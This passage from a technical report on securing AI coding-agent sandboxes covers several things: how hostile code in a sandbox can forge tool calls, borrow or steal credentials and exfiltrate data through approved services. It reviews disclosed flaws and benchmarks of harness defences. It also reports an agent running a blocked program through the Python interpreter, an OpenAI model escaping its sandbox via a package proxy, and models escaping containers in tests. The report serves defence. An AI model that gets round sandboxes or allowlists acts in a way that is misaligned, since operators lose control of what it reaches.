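Clone mode is good at stopping Git hooks and Git configuration, because Git doesn't transfer them when a developer fetches a branch. Virtual environments normally aren't transferred either, because teams don't commit them. But editor tasks, agent settings, build files and CI configuration can all be part of an ordinary commit. Fetching the commit doesn't run them, but they become active once the developer merges the branch or checks it out.

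Docker notes that even when the agent works on a copy, it can still read every file in the original repository folder, including untracked files that hold passwords. Some agents share a writable store of skills across sandboxes. The Japanese technology site @IT compares this store with Pillar's findings, since a skill changed in one sandbox becomes input to the next sandbox that loads it. @IT considers this a risk to other sandboxes rather than to the host, because the store doesn't run anything on the host by itself. An operator who runs jobs for different customers should give each job its own store, or no store at all.

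### Changes that a diff doesn't show

Docker rightly tells developers to treat files changed in a sandbox like a pull request from an untrusted contributor, but `git diff`, the usual tool for reviewing changes, omits several of the dangerous files. It never shows Git hooks, which are stored with Git's own data, so developers have to inspect them separately. It also omits new, untracked files. `git status` lists those but not ignored files, which usually include virtual environments and often personal settings such as `.claude/settings.local.json`. Of Pillar's four file-based findings, an ordinary review would probably catch only the editor task.

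When the sandbox and the host share a workspace, review may also come too late. The hook in CVE-2026-48124 ran as soon as the agent's turn ended, before the developer could read anything. Review is much more useful when the agent works on a copy of the workspace, because the files can't run on the host while someone checks them.

The test-repair service already works on a copy, so it mainly has to be careful about what it takes out of the sandbox. It should extract the changes to tracked files as a patch and leave the rest of the folder, including Git's data, behind. It can reject any patch that touches editor tasks, agent settings or CI configuration unless the change was requested in the issue. The preview is built from files the agent may have changed, so `deployPreview` should build it in a fresh sandbox and let the host publish only the finished output. The service should also push the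 branch to the customer's repository only after somebody has reviewed it, because the push could start a CI job with access to the customer's secrets.

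## Credentials and network access that sandboxed code can borrow

The test-repair service can keep its issue-tracker and hosting tokens on the host, because `readIssue` and `deployPreview` run there. Other credentials have to work from inside the sandbox. If the runtime is Claude Code or Codex, it calls a model provider from the sandbox, and each call requires a key. Installing a private package may require a registry token, and pushing a branch over SSH requires a private key. A hostile install hook running alongside the runtime may be able to use all of these credentials.

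The harm depends partly on whether sandboxed code can copy a credential or only use it. An attacker with a copy can use it from any computer until it expires or the owner revokes it. Without a copy, the attacker has to go through the program that holds the credential, and usually loses access when the sandbox stops.

A theft campaign in November 2026 shows how attackers can use copied credentials. TechRadar's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* reports that the haul included 2,989 credentials for AI services, and that the attackers used victims' paid AI and cloud accounts to extend the campaign. The credentials came from ordinary web servers, not agent sandboxes, but a copied key works the same way wherever it came from. Clubic's *En dix jours, un pirate dérobe plus de 50 000 identifiants* notes that patching a server doesn't disable the keys already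 stolen from it.

### A key in the environment

In the simplest design, the host passes the key into the sandbox as an environment variable when the session starts. The runtime reads the variable and sends the key with each request directly to the provider. An install hook normally inherits the variable too, so it can copy the key and do anything the key allows. An attacker who copies the key this way still has it after the session ends.

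Moving the key from the environment into a process's memory helps only if other processes can't read that memory. Daytona, which rents out sandboxes, kept its customers' API credentials in the memory of a process inside the sandbox. According to Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026), its default image let users become root without a password, so anyone with a shell in the sandbox could read the credential and impersonate the account that launched the sandbox. Custom images without root access weren't exploitable this way. Daytona patched every region on 9 April, the day a researcher reported the problem.

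Cloud platforms often supply temporary credentials instead of permanent keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* describes how researchers at the security company BeyondTrust ran commands in AgentCore's code-interpreter sandbox. They used a flaw in a helper that installs packages, then read the temporary credentials of the sandbox's role, an AWS identity with its own set of permissions. They did not escape the microVM around the sandbox. AWS fixed the flaw in version 1.6.1 of its Python library, BeyondTrust bypassed the fix, and AWS fixed it again in version 1.18.1.

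A copied temporary credential eventually expires, which limits how long an attacker can use it. Until then, the attacker can do everything the role allows, so the potential damage depends on the role's permissions.

### A placeholder that a proxy replaces

Docker Sandboxes, Docker's microVM product for agents, normally keeps the key out of the sandbox altogether. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a process that goes roughly like this:

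1. The developer stores the key on the host under the name of a service, such as `anthropic`.
2. The sandbox gets a placeholder, such as the text `proxy-managed`, where the key would normally be.
3. The runtime sends the provider a request containing the placeholder. The request has to pass through a proxy on the host, because the sandbox's network has no other way out.
4. The proxy checks whether the destination is one of the domains listed for that service. If it is, the proxy overwrites the authentication header with the real key and forwards the request.
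5. The provider's reply comes back through the proxy to the runtime.

The install hook can copy the placeholder, but the placeholder is useless anywhere else. The hook therefore can't steal the key, an advantage that an article on DZone sums up as "You cannot steal what you never had." But the hook can still send its own request to the provider, and the proxy will add the key to that too. The proxy can't distinguish the hook's requests from the runtime's, which makes it a confused deputy, much like Vercel's unpatched relay.

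With a borrowed model key, the hook could run up charges or exhaust the account's quota. With a GitHub token, it could read private repositories or push code, if the token's permissions allow that. This access normally ends with the session, but its effects may last. For example, if the token can register new keys, the hook could add the attacker's own key, which would let the attacker regain access without the sandbox.

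The proxy has to decrypt a request to change its header. Claude Code's command sandbox checks only the hostname and doesn't decrypt requests, so it can't insert a key. Docker runs two kinds of proxy and, according to its page on isolation, only the one that programs are configured to use inserts credentials. Requests from a program that ignores the proxy settings are still subject to the network rules, but they get no key.

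A developer can accidentally leave gaps in the masking. The OAuth passthrough configuration option sends real login tokens into the sandbox. For secrets that don't fit one of the listed services, the proxy replaces the placeholder only in a request's headers, so a service that expects its key in the request body won't work. The proxy also can't hide a password left in a `.env` file in the workspace.

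Instead of storing a key, the developer can give Docker a command that fetches it on the host, perhaps from a password manager. Docker tells users to keep any helper script for this command out of folders the sandbox can write to, because the script runs on the host.

### A socket that signs on request

An SSH agent is a program that holds private keys and signs data for other programs. By default, Docker Sandboxes connects the sandbox to the host's SSH agent. When `git push` runs in the sandbox, the SSH client contacts the Git server, requests a signature from the host's agent to prove the user's identity, and sends it to the server. The private key stays on the host, but according to Docker, any process in the sandbox can request a signature.

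The install hook can therefore log in as the developer without being able to copy the key. A login signature is of little use later, because SSH ties it to a single connection, but a signature on a Git commit stays valid after the sandbox is gone. The hook could write a malicious commit and have the SSH agent sign it, and colleagues who treat a signature as proof of authorship would have no reason to doubt that the developer wrote it.

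A Docker blog post warns that a forwarded SSH agent is a live credential and that only the network policy limits it, because an SSH connection needs a rule naming the exact address and port. The policy can limit logins but not commit signing, which needs only a connection to the agent. Developers who don't use SSH in the sandbox should turn forwarding off. Kits in Docker's newest format, described below, get no SSH agent unless they request one.

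| Design | What hostile code can copy | What it can do during the session | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in the environment | The key itself | Anything the key allows | A working key, until it expires or the owner revokes it |
| Placeholder and proxy | The placeholder, and any data the service returns | Anything the key allows at the listed domains | Changes made with the key, including any new credentials |
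| Forwarded SSH agent | Signatures | Log in to servers the network rules allow, and sign commits | Pushed changes and validly signed commits |

### The AI SDK's fallback

Vercel's Claude Code adapter uses either of the first two designs, depending on whether the sandbox can modify outgoing requests. If it can, according to AI SDK, the bridge receives placeholders and the adapter has the real credentials inserted into matching requests. If it can't, the adapter forwards the real credentials.

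A developer can therefore lose the protection by switching sandbox providers, even if the rest of the application's code stays the same. The agent would work as well as before. The safest way to check which design is in use is to start a session with a disposable key and look for that key in the bridge's environment.

By default, the adapter searches the host's environment variables for a credential for AI Gateway, Vercel's service for reaching many models through one account, and then for one from Anthropic. If it finds neither, it tries to use a Claude subscription that is signed in on that machine. On a laptop, this could put a developer's personal login into the sandbox if the sandbox doesn't support placeholders. An application can prevent this by passing in its own credentials, which the adapter then uses instead of searching the host's environment.

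The `credentialForwarding` setting lets the application supply a function that can change each credential just before it enters the sandbox. The function receives either the real value or a masked one, so it could replace a permanent key with a short-lived one when masking isn't available. According to AI SDK, the function controls only which values are forwarded, not which credentials the adapter can read on the host.

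Developers can also set ordinary environment variables for Claude Code through the adapter. The documentation describes no masking for these, so they are a poor place for secrets. The Pi adapter avoids most of the problem because Pi calls the model from the host, so its model key doesn't need to enter the sandbox.

### A changed kit and CVE-2026-136998

The placeholder design protects real keys only if the proxy sends them to the right servers. In November 2026 a security researcher showed that Docker's proxy could send them to servers the user had never approved.

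The flaw involved kits, which are packaged configurations for Docker Sandboxes. Anyone can write a kit, and it can declare the credentials an agent needs, network rules, startup commands and extra files. The first time a developer runs a third-party kit that needs a credential, Docker asks for approval and saves a credential binding, which records the service and the domains that may receive the credential.

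IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese news report with one of the fuller accounts of the flaw, says that on later runs the affected versions checked only whether the developer had approved the service and ignored the recorded domains. If a developer had approved a kit that sent an Anthropic key to Anthropic, and an update to the kit named an attacker's server instead, the proxy would send the real key there without requiring new approval.

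Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw. Endor Labs published *CVE-2026-136998* on 30 November, the day Docker released the fix. The flaw affects versions from 0.43.0 until the fix in 0.55.0. It covers 13 built-in services that share the faulty code: Anthropic, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Droid, GitHub, Google, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenAI, OpenRouter and xAI. Endor Labs scored it 8.2 out of 10, according to *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys* (Faisal, 2026). PCQuest says that the demonstration used a test Anthropic credential and that the published findings don't confirm widespread exploitation.

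The attacker had to control a kit that the developer had already approved, either by being its author or by compromising the author's account. An install hook in a customer's repository wouldn't normally have that control. But the attack didn't require escaping the microVM, and it gave the attacker a copy of a key that had never entered the sandbox.

Docker says a kit's own injection rules and network permissions also limit which requests can carry a credential. These limits do little against a hostile kit, because the kit's author writes both. The binding was the main safeguard the kit's author didn't control, apart from any network policy set by the developer's company, and the software wasn't enforcing it.

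Version 0.55.0 enforces the approved destinations, separately for API keys and OAuth logins, and treats a binding that lists no destinations as missing. When nobody is there to approve a missing binding, Docker starts the sandbox without the credential, so an unattended job that relied on a binding without destinations may fail after the upgrade. An operator can avoid this by running the kit interactively once or by adding the domains to the bindings file.

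SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises users to review their approvals and to replace their keys if they see suspicious activity. This advice may be too lax, because Docker's log recorded that Docker had allowed a connection but not that it had added a key, so a theft looked like ordinary traffic. Anyone who ran a third-party kit on an affected version would do better to replace the keys the kit could use, even if the log shows nothing suspicious.

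### What an approved service can do

Even if every key goes to the right place, hostile code can use the services on the sandbox's allowlist, the list of destinations it may contact. An operator usually adds a destination for one purpose, but approving it also gives the sandbox access to everything else the service offers callers.

Domain allowlists typically include GitHub because the agent needs it to fetch code, but people can also publish data there. According to Docker, a poisoned npm package in the theft campaign known as s1ngularity searched developers' computers for tokens and SSH keys, and the attackers stored the stolen data in public repositories created for the purpose. Those computers weren't sandboxes, but a filter that checks only the domain wouldn't have distinguished such a repository from the developer's own.

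Other services can open connections that the sandbox can't. A package proxy is an internal server that downloads packages from public registries for other machines, so it needs internet access even when they have none. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under internal evaluation got out of its sandbox through a package proxy on its allowlist and reached Hugging Face's production systems, according to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026).

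GitLab concludes that an allowlist gives a workload "the reach of any destination it can take over", and that operators should secure such a destination as if it faced the internet. For a package proxy, it recommends letting build machines download files but blocking their access to administration functions, which they never need. It also recommends letting the proxy connect only to the registries it serves, and watching for unusual traffic. The limit on outgoing connections is probably the most valuable of these measures, because it can still contain an attacker who has taken over the proxy, as long as something other than the proxy enforces it.

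An attacker may be able to use an approved server without taking it over. In October 2026 the security startup AIR disclosed a flaw in the network filtering of Vercel Sandbox. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that code in the sandbox could make an approved server contact an attacker's server and pass data to it. The sandbox itself never connected to the attacker's server, so only permitted traffic reached its filter.

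Niv Hoffman, a co-founder of AIR, said Vercel had told his company that it needed time to work out how to patch the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment, so this account comes only from AIR, which has an interest in publicity for its finding. The account is still plausible, because the weak step happens on a server that Vercel may not run. AIR had found no sign of exploitation but couldn't rule it out.

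Filters can also leave a whole type of traffic unchecked. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in Docker Sandboxes, whose allowlist covered web requests but not DNS, the system that translates domain names into addresses. Untrusted code could therefore send data out in DNS lookups. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) lists the affected versions as 0.13.0 up to, but not including, 0.33.0. Docker now applies its network policy to DNS lookups too.

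Placeholders limit the damage from leaks like these, because a leaked placeholder is useless. They don't protect the customer's source code, which the agent has to read.

### Controls on borrowed credentials

The user or operator should set the destinations for each credential, and the proxy should check them on every request. When a private package registry handles logins on a separate server, Docker's proxy sends the registry password there only if the connection is encrypted and both the host and the path match exactly. Most of its other rules cover whole domains. The built-in GitHub service covers six, including the one for gists, which are text snippets that users can publish. Binding a token to those domains keeps it from reaching a stranger's server, but it doesn't stop hostile code from publishing something through GitHub.

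The credential's permissions determine what the code can do at an approved destination. It is better to use a token limited to one repository and a key that expires with the job. BeyondTrust similarly advises giving a sandbox no AWS role if its code needs no AWS access. The test-repair service could create a model key for each job, with a spending limit set by the provider.

A spending limit has to be set at the provider or the proxy. The `maxBudgetUsd` setting in Vercel's adapter stops a Claude query when its estimated cost gets too high, but it only applies to queries made through Claude Code. It wouldn't count spending by an install hook that calls the provider directly.

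Docker makes secrets available to every sandbox by default, but a developer can restrict one to a single sandbox. If an operator removes a restricted secret to cut off access and a general secret exists for the same service, the sandbox starts using the general one, which may be a more powerful key. Docker's newest kit format can also limit a credential to the setup phase, before the agent starts. That would keep a registry token away from the customer's tests, but not from install hooks that run during setup.

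A kit update should need new approval if it changes where a credential goes. Docker's documented rule is to ask for approval when a kit requests a domain that the binding doesn't cover, which keeps the prompts rare enough that people might read them. The rule doesn't apply to other changes, such as a new startup command that misuses a domain the developer has already approved, so teams should pin the version of each third-party kit they use and review updates as they would any other dependency.

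Finally, the proxy should log each use of a credential, including which credential it added, where the request went and which sandbox sent it. The kit flaw showed that recording only that a connection was allowed isn't enough. An operator could then compare the proxy's log with the harness's record of its model calls. Retries and background requests would cause some mismatches, but hundreds of extra calls during a package installation would be worth investigating. The proxy's log won't include signatures from a forwarded SSH agent, because those requests don't pass through the proxy. To cover them, the operator would need a log from the SSH agent, or an SSH agent that asks its owner to confirm each signature.

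## What tests show about the protection harnesses give

The flaws in Vercel's relay, DeepSeek's control server and Docker's credential proxy each show that a particular control failed, but not how often such controls work. To measure that, researchers have to attack a harness repeatedly and count the results, as several groups did in 2026. Most attacked with hostile text, so their results reveal more about prompt injection than about hostile install hooks.

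### Six harnesses with their security settings on and off

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked 40 harnesses for ten kinds of security mechanism, or 400 combinations. They confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 cases and absent in 83, and couldn't tell in the other 112. For closed-source products, they couldn't tell in more than half of the cases, so a customer often can't check a vendor's claim from public material. Users have to turn on 109 of the 205 confirmed mechanisms themselves. Barbaste and colleagues similarly found that sandboxes are optional or missing in several of the agents they examined.

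The team then ran 23 coding tasks on six harnesses: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. All six used the same language model, GLM-5.2, so differences in the results would come mostly from the harness. Each combination of task, harness and setting ran ten times, for 2,500 trials in total, each in a fresh Docker container.

In every task the user honestly asks for ordinary work, such as repairing a dependency file. The researchers planted something hostile in one or more of five places, which they call attack surfaces:

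- repository files, including documentation, comments and configuration
- instructions and skills written for agents, such as AGENTS.md
- tool descriptions and the replies that tools send back
- stored knowledge, such as case records the agent consults
- outside services and software that the task downloads or runs

The team tested nine mechanisms by comparing trials with each one on and off, keeping the other security settings the same. They left out the tenth, audit logging, because it records actions without stopping them. After each trial, a program outside the agent's environment checked how much of the requested work the agent had done and which of the attacker's aims had succeeded, such as deleting a file or sending out a planted secret. The percentages below are shares of these checks, and one trial usually includes several.

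| Mechanism | Attack success, off → on | Useful work, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Command allowlist | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| MCP permissions | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Prompt-injection filter (gptme only) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |
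| Path restriction | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Project trust | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80% |

Automatic approval differs from the other rows because turning it on removes a protection. The other rows show benefits, some with little harm to the agent's work. The denylist improved the work, partly because successful attacks had spoiled the agent's reports by putting signing-key material into them. The loss of useful work in the project-trust row comes entirely from Gemini CLI, which refused to start in a folder marked as untrusted. In the other four harnesses that the team could compare, useful work stayed at 100% and attack success fell from 75.8% to 50.4%.

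The table can't rank the mechanisms, because each one had its own two to four tasks and its own attacks.

### What the averages hide

Zhu and colleagues describe a trial of network isolation in which the agent has to install a dependency whose install hook sends data to an outside server. In Claude Code, every attack check succeeded with isolation off, and none did with it on. But isolation also blocked the package registry, so the package never arrived and its hook never ran. The test-repair service couldn't use this setting because it has to install dependencies. The result doesn't show how well a narrower rule, allowing only the registry, would have contained the hook.

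The average for path restriction combines very different results. In Codex, turning it on cut attack success from 100% to zero, and gptme's result was nearly as good. In Claude Code, attack success stayed at 97.5%, and in Qwen Code it barely changed. Users can't turn path restriction off in Gemini CLI or GitHub Copilot, where attacks succeeded in 95% and 90% of checks. These attacks used helper programs that wrote or deleted files outside the permitted folders. Codex restricts paths through a sandbox mode, which the operating system also applies to programs that a command starts. A harness that checks only the paths given to its own file tools would miss what a helper program does, which may explain the poor results elsewhere. All six products have path restriction, so comparing feature lists would not show an operator these differences.

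Command allowlists had a similar gap. Qwen Code blocked a malicious checking program that wasn't on its allowlist, so the agent ran the program through the Python interpreter, which was on the list. The attack and the legitimate task both succeeded completely. In another trial the agent finished the task without the program, so the program wasn't necessary.

The benchmark's denylist result probably overstates the protection denylists give. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers, including one on ShellSieve, a system that looks for ways around real denylists. ShellSieve tested 1,709 lists from GitHub and found 69.0% to 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass. The two results are compatible because the benchmark used fixed attacks, while ShellSieve kept trying alternatives. A denylist would also do little against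 an install hook, because the hook's commands don't pass through the harness.

When automatic approval was off, a second language model answered the permission requests, so the test doesn't show how people would have answered. With this reviewer, attack success ranged from 0% in Qwen Code to 81.7% in Codex. The reviewer was the same throughout, so much of the difference may come from which actions each harness requires approval for.

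Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that another model might give different results, and that containers and simulated services don't fully reproduce real deployments. They tested only harnesses whose source they could obtain. They also required nearly all ten mechanisms to be present, so the results describe unusually well-equipped products. Changing one mechanism at a time helps isolate its effect, but it doesn't show how well several work together.

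### Forty-seven attacks on OpenClaw

Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, kept the harness, OpenClaw, the same and changed the model. They wrote 47 scenarios in six categories: filter evasion, sandbox boundary violations, indirect prompt injection, supply-chain attacks and misuse of trusted system tools, attacks on resources or memory, and privilege escalation. They ran each scenario with and without a layer that checks tool calls before OpenClaw carries them out. The layer allows calls it classifies as safe, blocks the most dangerous ones and holds others for a person to approve.

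| Model | Defence rate at baseline | With the approval layer | Extra scenarios blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% | 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% | 2 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% | 1 |

The 91.5% comes mostly from Claude itself rather than the layer. With DeepSeek, 39 attacks got through at baseline, and the layer stopped only one of them. Shan and colleagues say the layer misses attacks its patterns don't cover, and that it checks each call separately, so it can miss an attack spread over several harmless-looking steps.

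The study leaves tests with human approvers to future work, so it is also unclear how much of the improvement would remain in real use. Anthropic's users approved about 93% of permission prompts, so real users might have approved some of the requests that the layer held.

### What a defence rate counts

In the OpenClaw study, the defence rate is the share of tested scenarios that were blocked. Claude with the approval layer blocked 43 of 47. Every scenario counts equally, so blocking a request to identify the operating system raises the rate as much as blocking an attempt to steal SSH keys. Adding easy scenarios to the test would also raise the rate without improving the protection.

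Real attackers don't choose evenly from the researchers' list, so this percentage isn't the probability that an attack on a real deployment will fail. HarnessSecurity-Bench counts individual effects within a trial, so its attack success rate can't be compared with 100% minus this percentage.

The study's most worrying figure, an average defence rate of 17% for sandbox escape, measures how often the models declined to reach outside the "sandbox", which was a folder on a Mac. At baseline, the researchers logged commands that reached outside the folder but didn't block them, so there was no operating-system boundary to escape. The figure doesn't apply to OpenClaw's Docker container, described earlier, which the study didn't test.

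The sample was small as well. The text describes three escape scenarios, although a table lists seven under sandbox boundaries. Claude's rate of 33%, the best of the six, fits one block out of three and can't come from seven. If the category did contain three, the average rests on 18 results, of which three were blocks. (DeepSeek's overall rate also happens to be 17%, but that is eight of 47.)

Shan and colleagues conclude that operators should use containers or virtual machines instead of relying on a folder rule. That advice is sound, though the study didn't measure how well containers or virtual machines would work.

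### Refusal by the model and enforcement by the operating system

A defence rate can combine the model's refusals with the harness's own safeguards. A model's refusal to delete a file depends on the text it received, so different wording or a model update might change the outcome. The baseline rates range from 17% to 83% across models in the same harness, so an OpenClaw user could lose most of this protection by switching to a cheaper model.

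When the operating system blocks a deletion, the model's judgement doesn't matter, because the kernel applies the same rule to commands from the model, a test suite or an install hook. A bug or bad configuration can still make the rule fail, but clever wording won't. Codex's path restriction stopped all the attack effects in its tests with the same model.

In the test-repair service, a model that refused all 47 OpenClaw scenarios would still not protect against a `deployPreview` request forged by an install hook. The operating system could stop the hook only if its rules also blocked the hook from reaching the relay.

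### Tests in which hostile code is the attacker

A few tests start with an attacker who can already run code. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models given a shell inside a container could read a file on the host. Each of the 18 tasks had a deliberately planted weakness of a known type, such as an exposed Docker control socket or an old kernel bug. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about half of their attempts, mostly on the easier tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, tested later with a much larger budget, solved every task at least once.

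These results measure the attacker's skill, since every container tested had a vulnerability. Marchand and colleagues warn against treating them as the likelihood of a compromise in a defended system. Still, an operator shouldn't count on a misconfiguration going unnoticed, because many attempts cost about a dollar.

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) comes closer to measuring a harness's defences. In its tests, the attacker controls everything in the agent's part of the system, including the runtime and any code it runs, and tries 74 attacks.

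| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Tool allowlist | 66 |
| Allowlist and an ordinary command sandbox | 56 |
| Commey's design | 2, with another 14 held for review |

The second row is a bad result for the standard combination, but it doesn't show how often real attacks succeed. Commey chose attacks that exploit one weakness, in which a check approves a name, such as a file path, and the program then acts on something else. Commey also wrote both the winning design and the attacks, although ten of the attacks replay publicly disclosed incidents. Rashidi's review finds that researchers throughout the field test defences against attacks they built themselves, and that none of the isolation papers it covers shares a benchmark with the access-control papers.

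Commey's design puts a broker between the agent and everything else. The agent can't open files or start programs itself, so it sends each request to the broker, which works out exactly which file or program the request would affect before deciding whether to allow it. Programs that the broker starts run in their own sandbox and can't connect to the broker, so an install hook couldn't send it a forged request. Vercel's unpatched adapters lacked this separation.

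The prototype has considerable drawbacks. It runs only on macOS, and it completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations but only four of seven longer workflows. Programs started by the broker can't use the network or start other programs, so a normal dependency install would probably fail. The test didn't cover attacks on the kernel or on the sandbox itself.

*V³AST-Bench* (2026) puts a harmful program inside a skill already installed for the agent. In one run, the agent tested the program on copies of the user's files in a temporary folder, but the program could still reach the real workspace and wrote ten junk files there. In another, the agent first ran the program with a separate filesystem root, saw the junk files appear and rejected it. The outcome depended on how carefully the agent handled the program, so these runs are weak evidence about the protection the harness gives.

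Published benchmarks therefore mostly test against a different attacker from the one that could exploit the Vercel flaws. None of the results above shows whether a commercial harness's relay rejects forged tool calls, or whether its control server ignores requests from sandboxed code. A useful test would give an agent a harmless tool that runs on the host, run an untrusted program beside the runtime, and count how often the tool ran without a matching call from the model. Researchers would need to repeat the test for new releases.

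A harness can have a security gap even when no attack succeeds in testing. *SaltBench* (2026), a benchmark of machine-checked software work, ran agents' commands in a sandbox but later found that the harness's own file-reading tool worked outside it. A planted test file confirmed the gap. The paper cautions that "an absence of exploitation is not a presence of protection". Another of its programs had been running without a sandbox, although a comment in the code said it had one.

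### What vulnerability records add

A vulnerability record can prove that a particular version of a real product had a flaw nobody had thought to test for, which a benchmark with fixed attacks may never discover. Rashidi checked two such records for Claude Code. Versions before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In versions before 2.0.65, a malicious repository could send out data, including API keys, before the user agreed. HarnessSecurity-Bench would probably have missed both flaws, because its project-trust tests set the folder's status in advance.

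At the Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 hacking contest, contestants demonstrated working attacks on Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. According to Rashidi, the rules required ordinary use of the agent and excluded attacks that needed an unsafe mode. The contest therefore showed that all three products had exploitable flaws in normal use, but it didn't show how many attempts an attacker would need or how many users were exposed.

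Vulnerability records have the same limitation. Those for the Vercel flaws list the conditions for an attack but not how many deployments met them. Records also usually lack evidence of exploitation. Only one database lists the Codex flaw as exploited, and this remains unconfirmed.

Counting vulnerability records is a poor way to compare products. A product that many researchers examine will have more records, and Pillar's findings likewise depended on where its researchers looked. A working attack that a vendor dismisses as outside its threat model may also never get a record.

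In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared the software behind five sandbox products. One, libkrun, had no published CVEs, but they could find no academic study of it and no regular fuzzing, in which developers feed a program malformed input to expose bugs. They called its clean record "absence-of-signal, not safety" and left it out of their ranking.

They also found that a published fix may take a long time to reach users. The developers of the isolation software usually had a fix ready when they announced a flaw, but sandbox products took anywhere from zero to more than 471 days to adopt it. An operator who reads that a flaw is fixed still has to check which version of the isolation software the sandbox product includes.

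## Matching controls to routes in one deployment

Suppose the test-repair service uses Vercel's Codex adapter and gives each job one microVM, which holds the runtime, the bridge and the customer's code. A hostile install hook in that microVM has five possible routes to something valuable, and a control that closes one may leave another open.

| Route | What prevents it | What only limits the harm | What does nothing |
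|---|---|---|---|
| Forged tool call | A relay that requires a one-time grant; a runtime on the host; no host-executed tools | Narrow tools, with sensitive arguments set on the host | A stronger virtual machine; safety training for the model |
| Control interface | An interface that sandboxed code can't reach, or a login it can't obtain | A disposable machine around the whole harness | Limits on where commands may write |
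| Trusted file | Read-only settings paths; building and opening the result only in a fresh sandbox | A separate copy of the workspace, with review before files leave it | Blocking the network; stopping the script afterwards |
| Borrowed credential | Making the authenticated request from the host | A credential proxy with fixed destinations; narrow permissions; a spending limit | One-time grants; a microVM |
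| Kernel or virtual-machine flaw | A patch for that flaw | A microVM with no host folders and no lasting secrets | Tool filters and approvals |

The entries assume that each control works as designed. A one-time grant, for example, prevents forgery only while the bridge is intact. A microVM, probably the first control most teams would think of, doesn't help against forged calls or borrowed credentials. Moving the runtime to the host helps with both, but puts the runtime next to the host's other secrets.

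### Fewer and narrower host tools

A forged call can do only what the host's tools allow, so the operator can limit the damage by applying least authority, which means giving each part of a system only the powers its task needs. The test-repair service needs no host tools if it fetches the issue before the session and publishes the preview afterwards.

Publishing after the session is simpler and safer, but the service could instead offer `deployPreview` for only part of the session. According to AI SDK, an application can choose a different set of tools for each turn, so the service could run the repair without any host tools and add `deployPreview` in a second turn once the tests pass. A background process from the install hook could still wait for that turn. With Codex, the adapter also starts a new thread when the tools change, so the model loses its memory of the repair.

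If the model must keep a deployment tool, the tool should be narrow. A general tool that passes any request to the hosting company would let a caller delete the production site, while `deployPreview` can only publish. The service can narrow `deployPreview` further by taking the branch name from the host instead of from the tool's input. AI SDK shows this pattern with an account lookup that takes no input from the model and gets the user's ID from the host. A forged call can then publish only the job's own branch. Hostile code may still have changed that branch, so previews should have their own domain, separate from the service's login pages.

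Anthropic does something similar for Git. It says that when Claude Code runs in its cloud, a proxy outside the sandbox checks details such as whether a push goes to the configured branch, and only then attaches the real GitHub token.

Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish three layers of control. Harness permissions control when an interactive session pauses, operating-system isolation limits what running code can reach, and application authorization determines which outside effects go ahead. The last layer "exists only if you write it". In the service, that layer would be a few lines inside `deployPreview` that check whether the job is still open, whether it has already published a preview and whether the commit is the one the service tested. These checks would run on the host, so they would apply equally to genuine and forged calls.

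Human approval is best kept for actions that are hard to undo, such as merging into a production branch or emailing a customer's users. The United Nations University (UNU) recommends explicit approval gates, and also that any action that changes something be reversible. A preview that expires after a day is mostly reversible, so the service could reasonably publish it without approval.

### Filters, permission modes and approvals

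Vercel's HarnessAgent has separate settings for which tools exist, which built-in tools need permission and which host tools need approval.

An application can list the tools it allows in `activeTools` or the ones it forbids in `inactiveTools`, but not both. HarnessAgent doesn't expose inactive host tools to the runtime, and the host rejects any call to one, so a forged request for an inactive tool should also fail. For built-in tools, enforcement depends on the adapter. The Codex adapter can disable file patches while leaving the shell on. It does this by installing a hook in Codex that denies patches, and according to AI SDK, the turn fails if Codex hasn't loaded and trusted the hook. The shell can still edit files, so this setting doesn't make the workspace read-only.

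Permission modes apply to the built-in tools.

| Mode | Runs without asking | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| `allow-all` (the default) | Reads, edits and shell commands | Nothing |
| `allow-edits` | Reads and edits | Shell commands |
| `allow-reads` | Reads | Edits and shell commands |

Codex doesn't support approval requests for built-in tools through the adapter, so the service has to use `allow-all`. OpenCode supports the stricter modes. It automatically approves edits only inside the session's working directory, and it checks where symbolic links lead. But an approved shell command can reach paths outside that directory, and AI SDK warns that the rules "are not a filesystem sandbox". The stricter modes would also do little to stop an install hook once somebody had approved the install command.

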